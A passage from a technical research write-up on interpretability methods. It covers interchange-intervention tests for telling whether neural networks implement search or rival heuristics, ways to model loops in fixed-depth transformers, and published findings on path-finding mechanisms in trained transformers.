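| Model | S from A | E₂ from C | E₂ from A | E₃ from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | right | right | left | straight |
| Stored answer | straight | left | left | left |
| Running comparison | right | left | right | straight |
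| Threshold rule | right | left | left | left |
| Action scores | straight | left | left | straight |

No two rows are the same, so these four swaps separate all five models. The threshold rule can be told apart from the search model without a swap. On source B it takes plan 1, which scores 6, although plan 3 scores 10, so its ordinary output already differs from the search model's. When such inputs are easy to construct, running them first saves effort.

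### Which rival does a language model resemble?

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, ran this kind of test on a selection step alone. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. With (3, 10) as the base and (60, 10) as the source, a successful swap made the model answer 3. If the network had stored the answer itself, the model would have answered 60. The network therefore stored the position of the larger number, which was first in the source, and the first number in the base was 3.

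For three numbers, they found something close to a running comparison. At each number after the first, the network computes a yes-or-no flag for whether that number is the largest so far. They suggest that it then answers with the last number whose flag is on.

Unlike the record B₂, a flag contains no score. Suppose the first two plans in a source score −5 and 1. Swapping B₂ into the base inserts "plan 2, with a score of 1". The base's plan 3 scores 2, so it wins and the output is "straight". Swapping the flag inserts only "yes". The third flag, which depends on the base's own three scores, stays off, so plan 2 wins and the output is "right". A researcher who had written only the record version would count "right" as a failure.

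The evidence for the flags is weaker than for the two-number result. With three numbers, IIA was too low to be informative, so Hindupur and colleagues measured how far each swap shifted the network's preference towards the predicted answer. The shifts show that the flags influence the choice, but not that the whole algorithm is right. The researchers also did not settle how the network reads the flags at the end.

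Wong and colleagues saw hints of a similar trace in multiple-choice questions. In the middle layers, the activations at an option's label differed depending on whether the previous option was correct. They suggest that the network may keep track of a "winner so far", but this suggestion is based on plots of activations, which don't show whether the network uses the trace.

### How often would a site with no effect pass?

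A site (a group of neurons proposed for some variable) with no effect on the output would score 37.5% on the earlier table of eight swaps. Other meaningless results can score higher, such as 50% for a site where any disturbance pushed the network to "right".

Random sampling usually makes this worse. Suppose the three plans' scores are independent draws from the same distribution and their first actions are random. Swapping one evaluation then changes the winning plan only a third of the time, and in a third of those cases the old and new winners have the same first action. The predicted output therefore changes in 2/9 of swaps, so a site with no effect on the output would score 78%. With ten plans, it would score 89%. For S, such a site would score 56%, because two random inputs often have the same winning index or lead to the same action.

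To deal with this problem, Geiger and colleagues (2021) called a pair "impactful" if the swap changes the high-level model's output. They tested all pairs of 1,000 examples from a logic task and looked for the largest subset of examples within which every swap succeeded, accepting only subsets with at least one impactful pair. That is a low bar, since a subset of 100 examples contains 9,900 ordered pairs and 9,899 of them could be uninformative. For the success rates at individual locations, they counted only swaps that changed the output label, which is a much better test. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) uses only pairs for which the predicted output differs from the original one.

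However, a swap can still be useful when search predicts no change in the output. If E₂ is swapped in from source A, search predicts "left", the same as the base output, but a running comparison predicts "right". Dropping this swap because the output shouldn't change would remove a good test of the running comparison. "No effect" is best treated as a fifth rival, and each swap tests the rivals that predict a different output from search.

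### Choosing the pairs

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for telling candidate models apart. The researcher lists the candidates, runs an intervention for which they predict different results, discards those whose predictions were wrong, and repeats until no allowed intervention separates the remaining candidates.

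In our example, we first swap in S from source A. If the output is "right", the remaining candidates are search, the running comparison and the threshold rule, and we can then distinguish search from the other two by swapping in E₂ from source C. Two swaps are enough to identify search if the network uses it, and three are enough to identify any of the five models. Real networks are noisy and we don't know in advance where their variables are, so each step needs many pairs of the same type.

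The guarantee holds only if the true model is on the list. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on image classifiers and found that it could fail without warning when a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. Twenty random interventions exposed 69% of the false guarantees. So it's worth adding some random swaps to the chosen ones, in case the network's algorithm isn't on the list.

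A good pair also has a predicted answer that is hard to get by accident. Hindupur and colleagues chose three numbers, a > b > r, with a and b in the source and r and b in the base. Swapping the position then gives r, which is the smaller number in the base and not the original answer for either input.

With only two possible answers, we can't tell from a flipped answer whether swapping an activation transferred the network's choice or merely disturbed it. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gemma-3-27B chose between two tasks. Copying the activation at the end of the user's turn from a prompt that listed the tasks in the opposite order flipped the choice in most cases, but only within a narrow range of layers. The paper calls this tentative evidence that the network stores its choice there. But disturbing the choice would also produce some of the predicted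 answers, because a flip can only go to the other task.

A set of pairs may fail to separate the rivals even when individual pairs do. If the winning plan's index and its action are usually correlated, testing one largely tests the other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoided this in their lists of 20 items by independently varying the positions their three mechanisms predicted, which gave 8,000 combinations.

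Mueller and colleagues also warn that careless sampling can leave out important cases. In their multiple-choice test, the pairs described earlier separate the correct option's position from the stored answer by changing both the position and the answer letters. Pairs that change only the letters keep the position the same, so swapping the position should do nothing, and a site with no effect would pass the test. With pairs that change only the position, swapping the position should produce the same letter as swapping the stored answer.

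### Reporting the score

If b is the share of swaps for which the search model predicts no change, a site with no effect scores exactly b. We can rescale the score so that such a site gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1:

adjusted score = (IIA − b) / (1 − b)

With b at 37.5%, an IIA of 70% becomes 0.52. But a single number doesn't show which swaps failed, so it's better to report accuracy separately for swaps that should change the output and swaps that shouldn't. A site with no effect gets 0% on the first kind and 100% on the second. It also helps to report how often the network gave each rival's prediction on the swaps where that rival and search predict different outputs.

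We can't choose between rivals by IIA alone. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers and compared seven causal models at each of its 12 layers. The model whose only variable is the final sum scored 100% at every layer, even the early ones, where the three numbers were still separate. Copying everything that the answer depends on has the same effect as copying the answer, so a large enough site always passes. They call this model trivial because it doesn't describe how the network computes the sum. A rival model that stores the answer can score higher than the search model in the same way.

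Another baseline is the result of copying the network's entire state at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares this with distributed alignment search, whose learned directions can have a larger effect than the whole state. This suggests that some of their effect comes from training them to produce the predicted answer and not from the network's own variable. Accuracy often doesn't show this excess. In 317 cases, both methods were right on every test pair.

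Copying the whole state is a useful comparison but not an upper limit, because it can bring along other variables. Hindupur and colleagues copied the whole activation at the second number from a source run on (55, 70) into a base run on (55, 33). The predicted answer was 33, but the model answered 30, taking the first digit from the base's 33 and the second from the source's 70. They compute IIA from the first digit only, so this counted as a success. Scoring the whole number made little difference for the narrower directions they rely on.

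### Do search and heuristics shade into each other?

Rubi Hudson, who writes about AI alignment, doubts that search and heuristics are separate. Hudson starts from Abram Demski's distinction between selection and control. A selection process can produce and evaluate many options before choosing one, while a control process produces only one and may never evaluate it. A thermostat is a control process because it turns the heat up or down by a fixed rule. But many selection processes generate only some of the options and judge them by rough heuristics, and we could describe a thermostat as searching over "up" and "down".

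The distinction between selection and control is even less clear in neural networks. One pass through the layers has a limited number of steps, so the network can't run a search of unbounded length and has to approximate it with a series of heuristics. Hudson concludes that selection and control are then both variations on a pile of heuristics, and that looking for single steps, such as evaluating or eliminating options, may be more practical than looking for a whole search.

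One reply is that we don't need a sharp definition of search as long as the models predict different outputs when we swap their internal values. Suppose the thermostat has a target of 20 degrees and the room is at 18. As a search, it scores "up" as 20 − 18 = 2 and "down" as −2, then picks the higher score. In a room at 21 degrees, the scores are −1 and 1. If we swap only the score for "up" from the warm room into the cold one, −1 is still higher than −2, so the heat goes up. As a controller, the thermostat has one variable, the target minus the temperature. Swapping that changes it from 2 to −1, so the heat goes down. Without a swap, the two models predict the same behaviour.

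A set of heuristics can together implement a well-defined step, as in Qwen's number comparison. Some of Qwen's neurons compare the two numbers only within limited ranges, and later neurons combine these local comparisons into one that works over the whole range. Even though the comparison is built from these special cases, the network holds the position of the larger number, and swapping it has the predicted effect.

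The reply works only against rivals that someone has written down. "A pile of heuristics" predicts nothing until we specify its variables, and if one version fails, a defender can always propose another. Proofs also show that many algorithms can fit the same network if the alignment is flexible enough.

We also can't tell two models apart when they agree on every swap we can make. Swapping the record B₂ always has the same effect as swapping E₁ and E₂ together, because only the better of the two can affect the result. If we can't change E₁ and E₂ separately in the network, we can't use swaps to find out whether it keeps both scores or only the better one.

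A network may also search on some inputs and use a shortcut on others. For such cases, Pîslar and colleagues use a combined model that assigns different inputs to different algorithms. On a logic task with 64 inputs, single models explained at most half of the inputs with perfect accuracy, while one combination explained 75%. We could use a combined model to measure how much of a network's behaviour search and shortcuts each explain, but whether to call the network's overall algorithm search would depend on how we define search.

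Hudson worries that search can generalize and find extreme plans unlike anything seen in training. A set of heuristics could match the search model on every swap we test and still fail on inputs unlike those in training. We would learn correctly from the swaps how the network chooses among familiar plans, but not whether it would choose the same way among unfamiliar ones.

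## How can a loop of varying length be written for a network of fixed depth?

A search that stops when it finds something good enough may take two steps on one input and twenty on another, but a language model with 32 layers uses all 32 for every token it produces. A causal model also has the same variables on every input.

The usual solution is to unroll the loop, which means writing one copy of its variables for each step. The score at step 3 and the score at step 4 are then separate variables, and no variable depends on itself. We still have to decide how many copies to write and what the later copies contain once the search has stopped. What they contain can change the IIA from 100% to 6%.

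### Bubble sort, one row per pass

Geiger and colleagues unroll a simpler loop, bubble sort, in *Causal Abstraction*. Bubble sort goes through a list of numbers repeatedly from left to right, carrying the larger number along and leaving the smaller one behind, until a pass changes nothing. A list can be any length, and longer lists may need more passes, so the causal model has infinitely many rows of variables, one per pass, with infinitely many positions in each. A list of three numbers fills three positions, and the rest hold ⊥, a padding value that marks a variable as unused on that input.

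Xᵢ is the i-th number in the list at the start of a pass, Zᵢ is the result of the i-th comparison, and Yᵢ is the number carried onward after it. With Y₀ = X₁, the rules are:

Zᵢ = True if Yᵢ₋₁ is greater than Xᵢ₊₁, otherwise False

Yᵢ = Yᵢ₋₁ if Zᵢ is True, otherwise Xᵢ₊₁

Xᵢ in the next row = Xᵢ₊₁ if Zᵢ is True, otherwise Yᵢ₋₁

If Xᵢ₊₁ is ⊥, there is nothing left to compare. Zᵢ and Yᵢ are then ⊥ too, and Xᵢ in the next row takes the value of Yᵢ₋₁.

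These rules differ from the ones printed in the paper, which don't sort. In the printed rules, True sometimes means "the carried number is larger" and sometimes "the carried number is smaller", Yᵢ and Zᵢ depend on each other, and the last number drops out of the list on every pass. A network that sorts correctly would appear to fail if it were tested against them.

For the list 3, 2, 1, the corrected model gives:

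| Row | X₁, X₂, X₃ | Z₁, Z₂ | Y₁, Y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 1 | True, True | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 3 | True, False | 2, 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | False, False | 2, 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | False, False | 2, 3 |

Rows 3 and 4 contain the same list, so the output is 1, 2, 3.

When the source is 1, 2, 3, Z₂ in row 1 is False. If we swap that value into this run, row 2 becomes 2, 3, 1, row 3 becomes 2, 1, 3, and row 4 becomes 1, 2, 3. The loop needs one extra pass, but the output stays the same. A maximum length that is enough for every input can still be too short after a swap. Two passes are enough to sort any three numbers, so someone might reasonably have ended the model at row 3, but after this swap that shorter model predicts 2, 1, 3 instead of 1, 2, 3.

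### Dropping and merging the rows

If we don't care how a single pass works, we can drop the Y and Z variables (marginalisation) and compute each row directly from the one before. The i-th number in the next row is the smaller of Xᵢ₊₁ and the largest of X₁ to Xᵢ. If the list ends at Xᵢ, it is the largest of X₁ to Xᵢ. The formula in the paper instead always reduces to the smaller of two neighbours, so it turns 3, 1, 2 into a list that starts with 1, 1.

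Geiger and colleagues next merge all the rows after the first, which leaves one variable per position in addition to the input. Each variable's value is the whole history of its position. In the example, the first position's history is 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on. The histories have to fit together as one run of the algorithm, so each depends on the others and the model has cycles. The last version keeps only the number each history settles on and links the unsorted list directly to the sorted one.

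As it stands, we can't test the version with histories by swapping values. Geiger and colleagues define interchange interventions for models that have inputs and outputs and no cycles. Equations that form a cycle may have several solutions or none, so there may be no single value to copy from the source. Setting a whole history would also mean setting infinitely many of the original variables, and Geiger and colleagues' definition of an intervention allows only finitely many. We can instead go back to a finite number of rows and swap one position in all of them at once. The last version has no cycles, but it has no variables between input and output to swap.

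Some networks resemble the version with cycles. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes Attractor Models, which refine a first guess until it almost stops changing, then read the answer from this approximate equilibrium. For such a network, the equilibrium may be a more natural variable than any particular step.

### A search that stops at the first good plan

A search loop needs at least four variables per step. Let Cₜ be the t-th plan on a list, Vₜ its value, Bₜ the best plan so far together with its value, and Hₜ a flag for whether the search has halted. The search halts as soon as it finds a plan with a value of 5 or more. If it finds none, it returns the best plan after the last step.

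The base input has plans worth 2 and 6, followed by plans worth 3 and 8 that the search never reaches. The source has plans worth 1, 3, 4 and 9.

| Step | Base: V | Base: B | Base: H | Source: V | Source: B | Source: H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | False | 1 | 1 | False |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | True | 3 | 3 | False |
| 3 | unused | ? | ? | 4 | 4 | False |
| 4 | unused | ? | ? | 9 | 9 | True |

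One way to fill the variables left over after the search halts is to copy the finished result forward. B₃ and B₄ then both hold the base's plan worth 6, H stays True, and the output comes from B₄. Another way is to set them all to ⊥ and read the output at the step where the search halted. The two versions always give the same output on ordinary inputs.

Suppose we swap B₃ from the source into the base. If finished runs copy their result forward, B₄ copies whatever B₃ holds, and the output becomes the source's plan worth 4. This prediction is distinctive because the search had already found a better plan and 4 is below its threshold. If the later steps are padding, nothing reads B₃, and the output is still the base's plan worth 6.

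A third version also copies the result but has no memory of having halted. It works out H at each step from the current value of B. Since 4 is less than 5, the swap restarts the search, which moves on to the base's fourth plan and returns it. Swapping in the opposite direction, from base to source, gives another set of predictions:

| After the search halts | B₃ from source into base | B₃ from base into source |
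|---|---|---|
| Copy the result and stay halted | source's plan worth 4 | base's plan worth 6 |
| Pad with ⊥ and read at the halt | base's plan worth 6 | source's plan worth 9 |
| Copy the result and recheck the threshold | base's plan worth 8 | base's plan worth 6 |

The 9 in the second row requires an extra rule for handling ⊥, because the swap puts ⊥ into a search that is still running, which never happens on an ordinary input. If ⊥ counts as "nothing found yet", step 4 finds the plan worth 9. If ⊥ instead spreads to every later step, the search never halts and the model has no output.

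This can change a score substantially. Suppose that half of all plans are worth 5 or more, independently of one another, and that no two inputs share a plan. Suppose also that a network copies its results forward and stays halted, and a researcher tests B₃ against the padded model. The network and the model agree only if the searches on both inputs are still running at step 3. Each search has a 1/4 chance of getting that far, so the network and the model agree on 1/16 of the swaps, which gives an IIA of about 6%. The same network would score 100% against the copying model.

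### Does a finished result stay in place?

Language models are transformers, in which every layer adds its output to a running total of activations at each token position, and a mechanism called attention brings in information from other positions. A value in the running total stays there until a later layer removes it. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) designed transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, and they had to add components that reset old values to zero because leftovers from one round could interfere with the next. A variable is therefore copied forward if later layers do nothing, but a layer has to remove it to clear it. The final answer also comes from the last layer on every input, wherever the search stopped. For both reasons, the copying version is the better one to try first.

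In some networks we know exactly what the loop does. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a compiler that turns programs with loops into transformer weights. One of its programs checks whether a list of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Each position has a parity bit and a "done" flag. The bit starts as the input, and the flag starts as True only at the first position. In each layer, if a position isn't done but its left neighbour is, it replaces its bit with the XOR of the neighbour's bit and its own, and sets its flag to True. For the input 1, 0, 1, the bits go from 1, 0, 1 to 1, 1, 1 and then to 1, 1, 0. The final 0 means the number of 1s is even.

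A variable in this program keeps its value if no rule applies to it, so finished bits copy forward. But in every layer, the network clears the values that attention fetched from a neighbour. One network can therefore contain both variables that keep their values and variables that are cleared. Shaw and colleagues' interpreter also stops with an error if a program uses an undefined value, because the compiled network has no well-specified activation for it. A swap test that inserts ⊥ likewise has no well-specified activation to insert.

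A swap can also come too late to change the answer. The third position reads the second position's bit in layer 2. Swapping that bit after layer 1 changes the final answer, but swapping it after layer 2 doesn't, even though the bit is still there. If a search copies its best plan from one position to another, the old copy may be easy to read with a probe but have no further effect, so the safest test swaps all the copies together.

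Activations in trained looped networks don't always settle. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) studied eight models that run the same block of layers several times for each token. It counted a token as settled if the last changes in its activations were less than a quarter the size of the first ones. In the three models that receive the prompt again at every repetition, 98–100% of tokens settled. Among models that receive it only once, 93–96% of tokens settled in Ouro-2.6B but only 10–19% in Ouro-1.4B.

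Yet in the Ouro models, the most likely next token usually didn't change after the first repetition. The answer can stay the same while the activations that encode it keep changing. An alignment that works for B₃ may fail for B₄ even if both encode the same plan, so the alignment has to be checked at each repetition.

During training, Ouro also learned an exit gate that predicts when to stop. Although the gate seems to match H, it fires 3.2 to 4.1 repetitions after the answer is fixed, so a researcher who read the result there would be looking well after the choice. These measurements come from arithmetic, mathematics and other text tasks, so they don't show how the models would handle a search over plans.

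We also can't assume that results keep copying forward for as long as we run the network. Ouro was trained with four repetitions. When Olszowiec and colleagues ran the 1.4B model for six, its accuracy at predicting the next word of the prompt fell from 0.605 to 0.580. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that models with unstable activations don't behave consistently beyond the number of repetitions used in training. A high-level model of such a network should therefore have no more steps than the number of repetitions used to train the network.

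### Where to cut the loop

A network with a fixed number of layers can run only a limited number of loop steps. If each step takes two layers, a 32-layer network can run at most 16 steps, and fewer if it needs layers to read the input and write the answer. If the network still solves problems that need 20 steps, it isn't running that loop one step at a time. This check takes little work and can rule out a high-level model before anyone runs a swap.

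Random inputs may rarely reach the later steps of a 16-step model. If half of all plans are good enough to stop the search, only one input in 512 reaches step 10. Both inputs reach it in only one random pair in 262,144, so nearly every random swap of B₁₀ would involve at least one finished search. The researcher has to construct inputs that produce long searches, and should report the results for swaps between two running searches separately from the rest. Swaps between finished and running searches are still useful because they show what the network does with a finished result.

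A high-level model that keeps only the final value of B has one variable, works for any length and needs no padding. But, as with the index S on its own, a successful swap would show only where the network stores its choice, not how it made that choice.

### One edge per layer, or doubling

How many steps fit depends on what one step can do. Consider a network that has to decide whether there is a route between two points in a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) joined by links (edges). A search that follows one edge per round needs 20 rounds for a route of 20 edges. But if the network knows which vertices are within four edges of each other, it can find every pair within eight edges in a single round, by looking for a vertex in the middle. Each round doubles the distance:

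| Rounds | One edge per round | Doubling | Tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 | 243 |
| 7 | 7 | 128 | 2,187 |

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can carry out the doubling version. Their design uses 18 layers for setting up and reading the answer, plus two for each round. A 32-layer network can fit seven rounds, which is enough for any graph with up to 128 vertices. With the same layer counts, a search that followed one edge per round would reach only vertices within seven edges of the start. The design saves layers by using many more token positions, one for every ordered triple of vertices, which adds about 2.1 million positions for 128 vertices.

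Each layer can also triple the distance covered. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a simplified transformer in which attention multiplies three copies of the table of known connections. With L layers, it can handle every graph whose longest shortest path has at most 3ᴸ edges. They also proved that, if its weights are nonnegative, it must fail on some graph where that path has 3ᴸ + 1 edges. When they trained such networks, two layers were reliable up to a distance of 9 and three layers up to 27.

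The limit also affects which rival to expect. Ye and colleagues showed that training on graphs within the limit favours the algorithm, whereas training on too many graphs beyond it favours a shortcut, which is to predict that two vertices are connected if both have many edges. An ordinary two-layer transformer was almost perfect on random graphs like those it was trained on, but it almost never got the whole graph right when the graph was two separate chains of ten vertices each. The longest path in those chains is nine edges, so a two-layer network could in theory have solved them. Having enough layers for a search is therefore weak evidence that a network performs one.

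Path-finding experiments also suggest that a transformer's reach comes closer to doubling with each layer than to growing by one edge. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), the reach of trained transformers grew exponentially with the number of layers.

### The same loop in parallel form

We can rewrite the search that stops at 5 in a similar way, by splitting the list of plans in half and searching both halves at once. If the search of the left half halts, we take its result. Otherwise, we take the better of the two results. In the base input, the search of the left half (2, 6) halts at 6 and the search of the right half (3, 8) halts at 8, so the result is 6, as before. If we keep splitting the halves, we can search 20 plans in five rounds of comparison.

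The parallel form gives the same output as the loop on every input, but it has different variables. It evaluates plans that the loop never reaches, and its output doesn't depend on any variable for B₃, the best of the first three plans. A researcher looking for B₃ in a network that uses the parallel form would find nothing, although the network does compare plans. The parallel form also has a variable that the loop lacks, the result of plans 3 and 4. Copying its value from the base into the source gives the base's plan worth 8, because the source's left half (1, 3) never halted.

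*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) writes out both forms of a loop before testing for them. Its models read a series of rearrangements of a few objects and had to give the final order. In the sequential form, the network applies one rearrangement per layer, then copies the finished order through the remaining layers. In the parallel form, it combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, the pairs into fours, and so on.

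To distinguish them, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in the series and then restored the original activations in one layer, for all tokens up to a certain position. If the network works one step at a time, the effect of the first rearrangement reaches the fifth token after four layers. If it doubles, the effect reaches the sixteenth. The number of tokens they have to restore therefore grows linearly with depth in the first case and exponentially in the second.

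Models across a range of sizes and architectures showed no evidence of using the step-by-step form. Some used the doubling form. Others first computed whether the overall rearrangement was even or odd, a shortcut that rules out half of the possible orders, and then used doubling to choose among the rest.

Shaw and colleagues' experiments with trained transformers support the same conclusion. Besides the parity loop, they wrote a program that counts all the 1s in a single layer and checks whether the total is odd. They trained transformers on lists of up to 20 digits, then tested them on longer ones. The transformers handled some longer lists, but not lists with more 1s than they had seen in training. The counting program fails in the same way when it has rules only for the totals in the training data. Shaw and colleagues conclude that the trained models behave most like the program with the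 fewest layers, though they inferred this from outputs rather than from swaps.

We should therefore write the parallel form as a rival to any loop whose steps can be grouped this way. Knowing how many layers a round takes helps us match its rounds to layers. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on a rearrangement task and found that handling a series twice as long took about 4.8 more layers. Their theoretical design needs four more layers for each doubling if every layer can have its own weights, and eight if the network repeats the same block.

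Grouping is harder when each new plan depends on the result of the last one. The right half then can't start until the left half has finished, unless the network computes in advance what it would do for every possible result. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that, unless a widely held conjecture is false, networks whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length can't solve some problems, such as computing the output of a logic circuit. Looping the layers doesn't remove this limit. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that a network that repeats a fixed block is no more powerful than a circuit whose depth grows with the number of repetitions.

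### Putting the steps somewhere else

A language model that writes out its reasoning can spread a search over many passes through its layers, doing one step per token, because each new token gets its own pass. Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree*, designed transformers with at most two layers that run depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm in this way. Depth-first search follows a path to its end before backing up. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest routes from a starting vertex by repeatedly visiting the unvisited vertex nearest to the start.

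Their description of Dijkstra's algorithm is almost a causal model already. Each step starts with the shortest distances found so far, the current vertex and the set of visited vertices. A rule then updates the distances, picks the next vertex and marks it as visited. With n vertices this takes n − 1 steps, so a graph of 128 vertices needs 127, compared with seven rounds of doubling. Letting the network write a few tokens wouldn't make up for the missing steps. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, a transformer of fixed depth gains essentially no power if the number of steps it writes grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

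The alignment now matches step 3 to a token position instead of a layer, and a short search produces fewer tokens. But the swap becomes harder to control. If swapping the current vertex at step 3 changes the next token, the network then reads its own changed text and may stop earlier or later than either original run, so the high-level model has to follow the new run to its end. The text is also part of the search's memory, so replacing only the activations at step 3 may leave an old copy of the current vertex in the tokens already written.

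Recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into the same layers, are a middle option. Each repetition, or tick, can be one step of the search, with no text in between, as may happen in some networks that play Sokoban. Looped language models similarly reuse their layers within a single token. Because every tick uses the same weights, we can predict that the same neurons should hold the best plan at every step, which is a stronger prediction than we can make for ordinary layers. Olszowiec and colleagues found some support for this in their eight models, where the parts that perform attention kept their roles from one repetition to the next. But activations drift in Ouro-1.4B, which is a reason to test each tick separately before pooling the results.

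Compilers let researchers practise on all of these arrangements. *Loom* (2026) keeps a program and its data in a state of fixed size, and contrasts this with an earlier seven-layer transformer that runs programs as a growing series of tokens. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) builds on compilers that put a working processor inside an existing language model, Qwen3.5-4B. In a compiled network, the researcher knows when the loop ends and where its result goes, so a low IIA points to a mistake in the padding, the alignment or the choice of swaps. Shaw and colleagues warn that compiled networks may differ from trained ones. For example, their longest program, which translates simple commands into sequences of actions, needs up to 512 layers. Transformers with as many as 512 layers in total, trained on the same task, didn't learn a step-by-step method that worked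 on the harder test commands.

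## What search steps have been found in transformers that find paths?

Path-finding suits this kind of test because we have exact descriptions of the possible algorithms, and the researcher decides how many steps each problem takes. Several groups have trained transformers on small graphs and matched parts of the transformers to the steps of an algorithm. Some of these networks work back from the goal, others merge sets of reachable vertices, and one seems to estimate distances without following a route, but hardly any of them compare plans.

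### Climbing from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a network with six layers and 1.2 million parameters on trees with 16 nodes. Each input lists the edges of a tree, then names a leaf as the goal and the root as the starting point. The network has to output the path from the root to the goal, and it did this correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

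Brinkmann and colleagues hypothesize that the network climbs the tree from the goal. Each node has only one parent, so climbing involves no choices, whereas descending would require working out at every fork which branch contains the goal. Layer 1 copies each edge's parent to the token for its child, and copies the goal to the last token. In each later layer, an attention head that they call a deduction head finds the edge leading to the current node and copies that edge's parent to the last token. Six layers can therefore climb at most five edges. As a causal model, this is a serial loop with one variable per layer, each set to the parent of the previous node.

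They tested it with causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. The researcher replaces an activation with its value on another input where, according to the hypothesis, the matching variable has the same value. Everything else that differs between the two inputs should be irrelevant at that place, so the network should perform as well as before. For the head in layer 3, for example, the other input is a different tree with the same node two edges above the goal. The score compares losses, which measure how wrong the predictions are:

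$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{random}}}$$

Here "random" is a model that treats all outputs as equally likely. The score is 1 if the replacement doesn't make the network worse and 0 if it leaves the network no better than guessing. For paths of up to five edges, the score was close to 1.

Every replacement in this test should leave the answer unchanged, so a head with no influence on the output would also score 1. A swap between trees where the variable differs would be harder to pass by accident. Suppose the base tree has the branches 1→2→4→5 and 1→3→6→7, with goal 5, and the source tree has the branches 1→2→6→7 and 1→3→4→5, with goal 7. The right next step from the root is 2 in both trees, but the node above the goal is 4 in the base and 6 in the source. If we swap the 6 into the base, the next layer should climb from 6 to 3, so the network should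 step to 3. If the head stored the answer instead of the node above the goal, the network would still step to 2 after the swap.

A researcher who expected the network to search forward from the root might have labelled layer 2 "the root's children". The matching replacement would then come from a tree where the root has the same children but a different node is above the goal. The network's performance would drop, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it doesn't search.

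On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still fit the description, but those in the last two do not. When Brinkmann and colleagues scrubbed the later heads as if they were deduction heads, the network made confident mistakes. Two other mechanisms help explain why.

One of them runs the same climb in parallel from other nodes. It uses tokens that carry no information the network still needs, such as commas, as working memory. The network climbs at these "register tokens" from subgoals that it picks before the goal has appeared in the input. If the last token then holds B→C→goal and a register token holds A→E→B, the network can join them into a path from A to the goal. Replacing the activations at the register tokens after layer 4 had no effect when the goal was up to four edges away, almost none at five, and a significant effect beyond that. A causal model with a single loop is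 therefore wrong for long paths, although the network is still climbing.

The other mechanism is a fallback that looks one step ahead. In the last two layers, each edge lowers the score of the node it leads to and raises the score of the node it comes from, but the heads skip edges that leave the current node. If all edges count equally, a child of the current node gets +1 if it has one child of its own and 0 if it is a leaf. Elsewhere in the tree, nodes with one child get 0 and leaves get −1. The network therefore favours children of the current node that have children of their own.

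This fallback is the part of the network that most resembles the three-plan model. The children are the candidates, and the network scores each one and picks the highest. The climb has no candidates, evaluations or selection step, though it does most of the pathfinding.

Star graphs provide weaker evidence of a similar climb. In a star graph, several branches of equal length extend from a central node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked networks for the first node on the branch that leads to the goal, without letting them write any intermediate steps. An eight-layer network with 1.6 million parameters learned to solve graphs with three-node branches but not four-node branches, and adding layers didn't help.

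With three or more branches, the networks that succeeded concentrated their attention on the edges between the goal and the centre, while those that failed spread it evenly. With only two branches, even a successful network spread its attention evenly, perhaps because it could try one branch and choose the other by elimination. These results come from observing attention rather than from swaps, so they don't show that the network uses the nodes in that order.

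The errors of larger, fine-tuned language models are also consistent with a climb. These models could learn branches of up to five nodes. On branches longer than those in training, their wrong answers were mostly nodes further along the correct branch. A climb that runs out of steps would produce this error, whereas a guess among the centre's neighbours would usually land on a wrong branch.

Models that had learned to solve five-step problems could solve some problems with up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that the difficulty is in discovering the method, not carrying it out.

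The training objective also affects which search steps a transformer learns. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compares networks trained to predict one token at a time with networks trained to predict several. On star graphs with two branches, only the networks trained to predict several tokens attended sharply to the goal and worked backwards from it.

### Merging sets of reachable vertices

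In most graphs, unlike in trees, several edges can lead to the same vertex. Saparov and colleagues studied such graphs in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They trained a six-layer network with only 16 numbers per token on 883 million examples. Given a directed graph without cycles, a start and a goal, the network had to output the next vertex on a path between them. The graphs had up to 41 vertices.

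They hypothesize a parallel merge, in which the token for each vertex stores a set of vertices that can be reached from it, and each layer combines overlapping sets. If vertex 1 can reach 3 and vertex 3 can reach 5, the merged set for vertex 1 includes 5. The network would do this for all vertices at once, including those that turn out to be irrelevant. It may also store, for each vertex, a set of the vertices that can reach it.

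To test this, Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the computation separately for each input:

- They set individual attention weights to zero or to a high value, and kept the connections that affected the network's answer or a later connection that mattered.
- They changed vertex labels and positions in the input to find out what each connection depended on.
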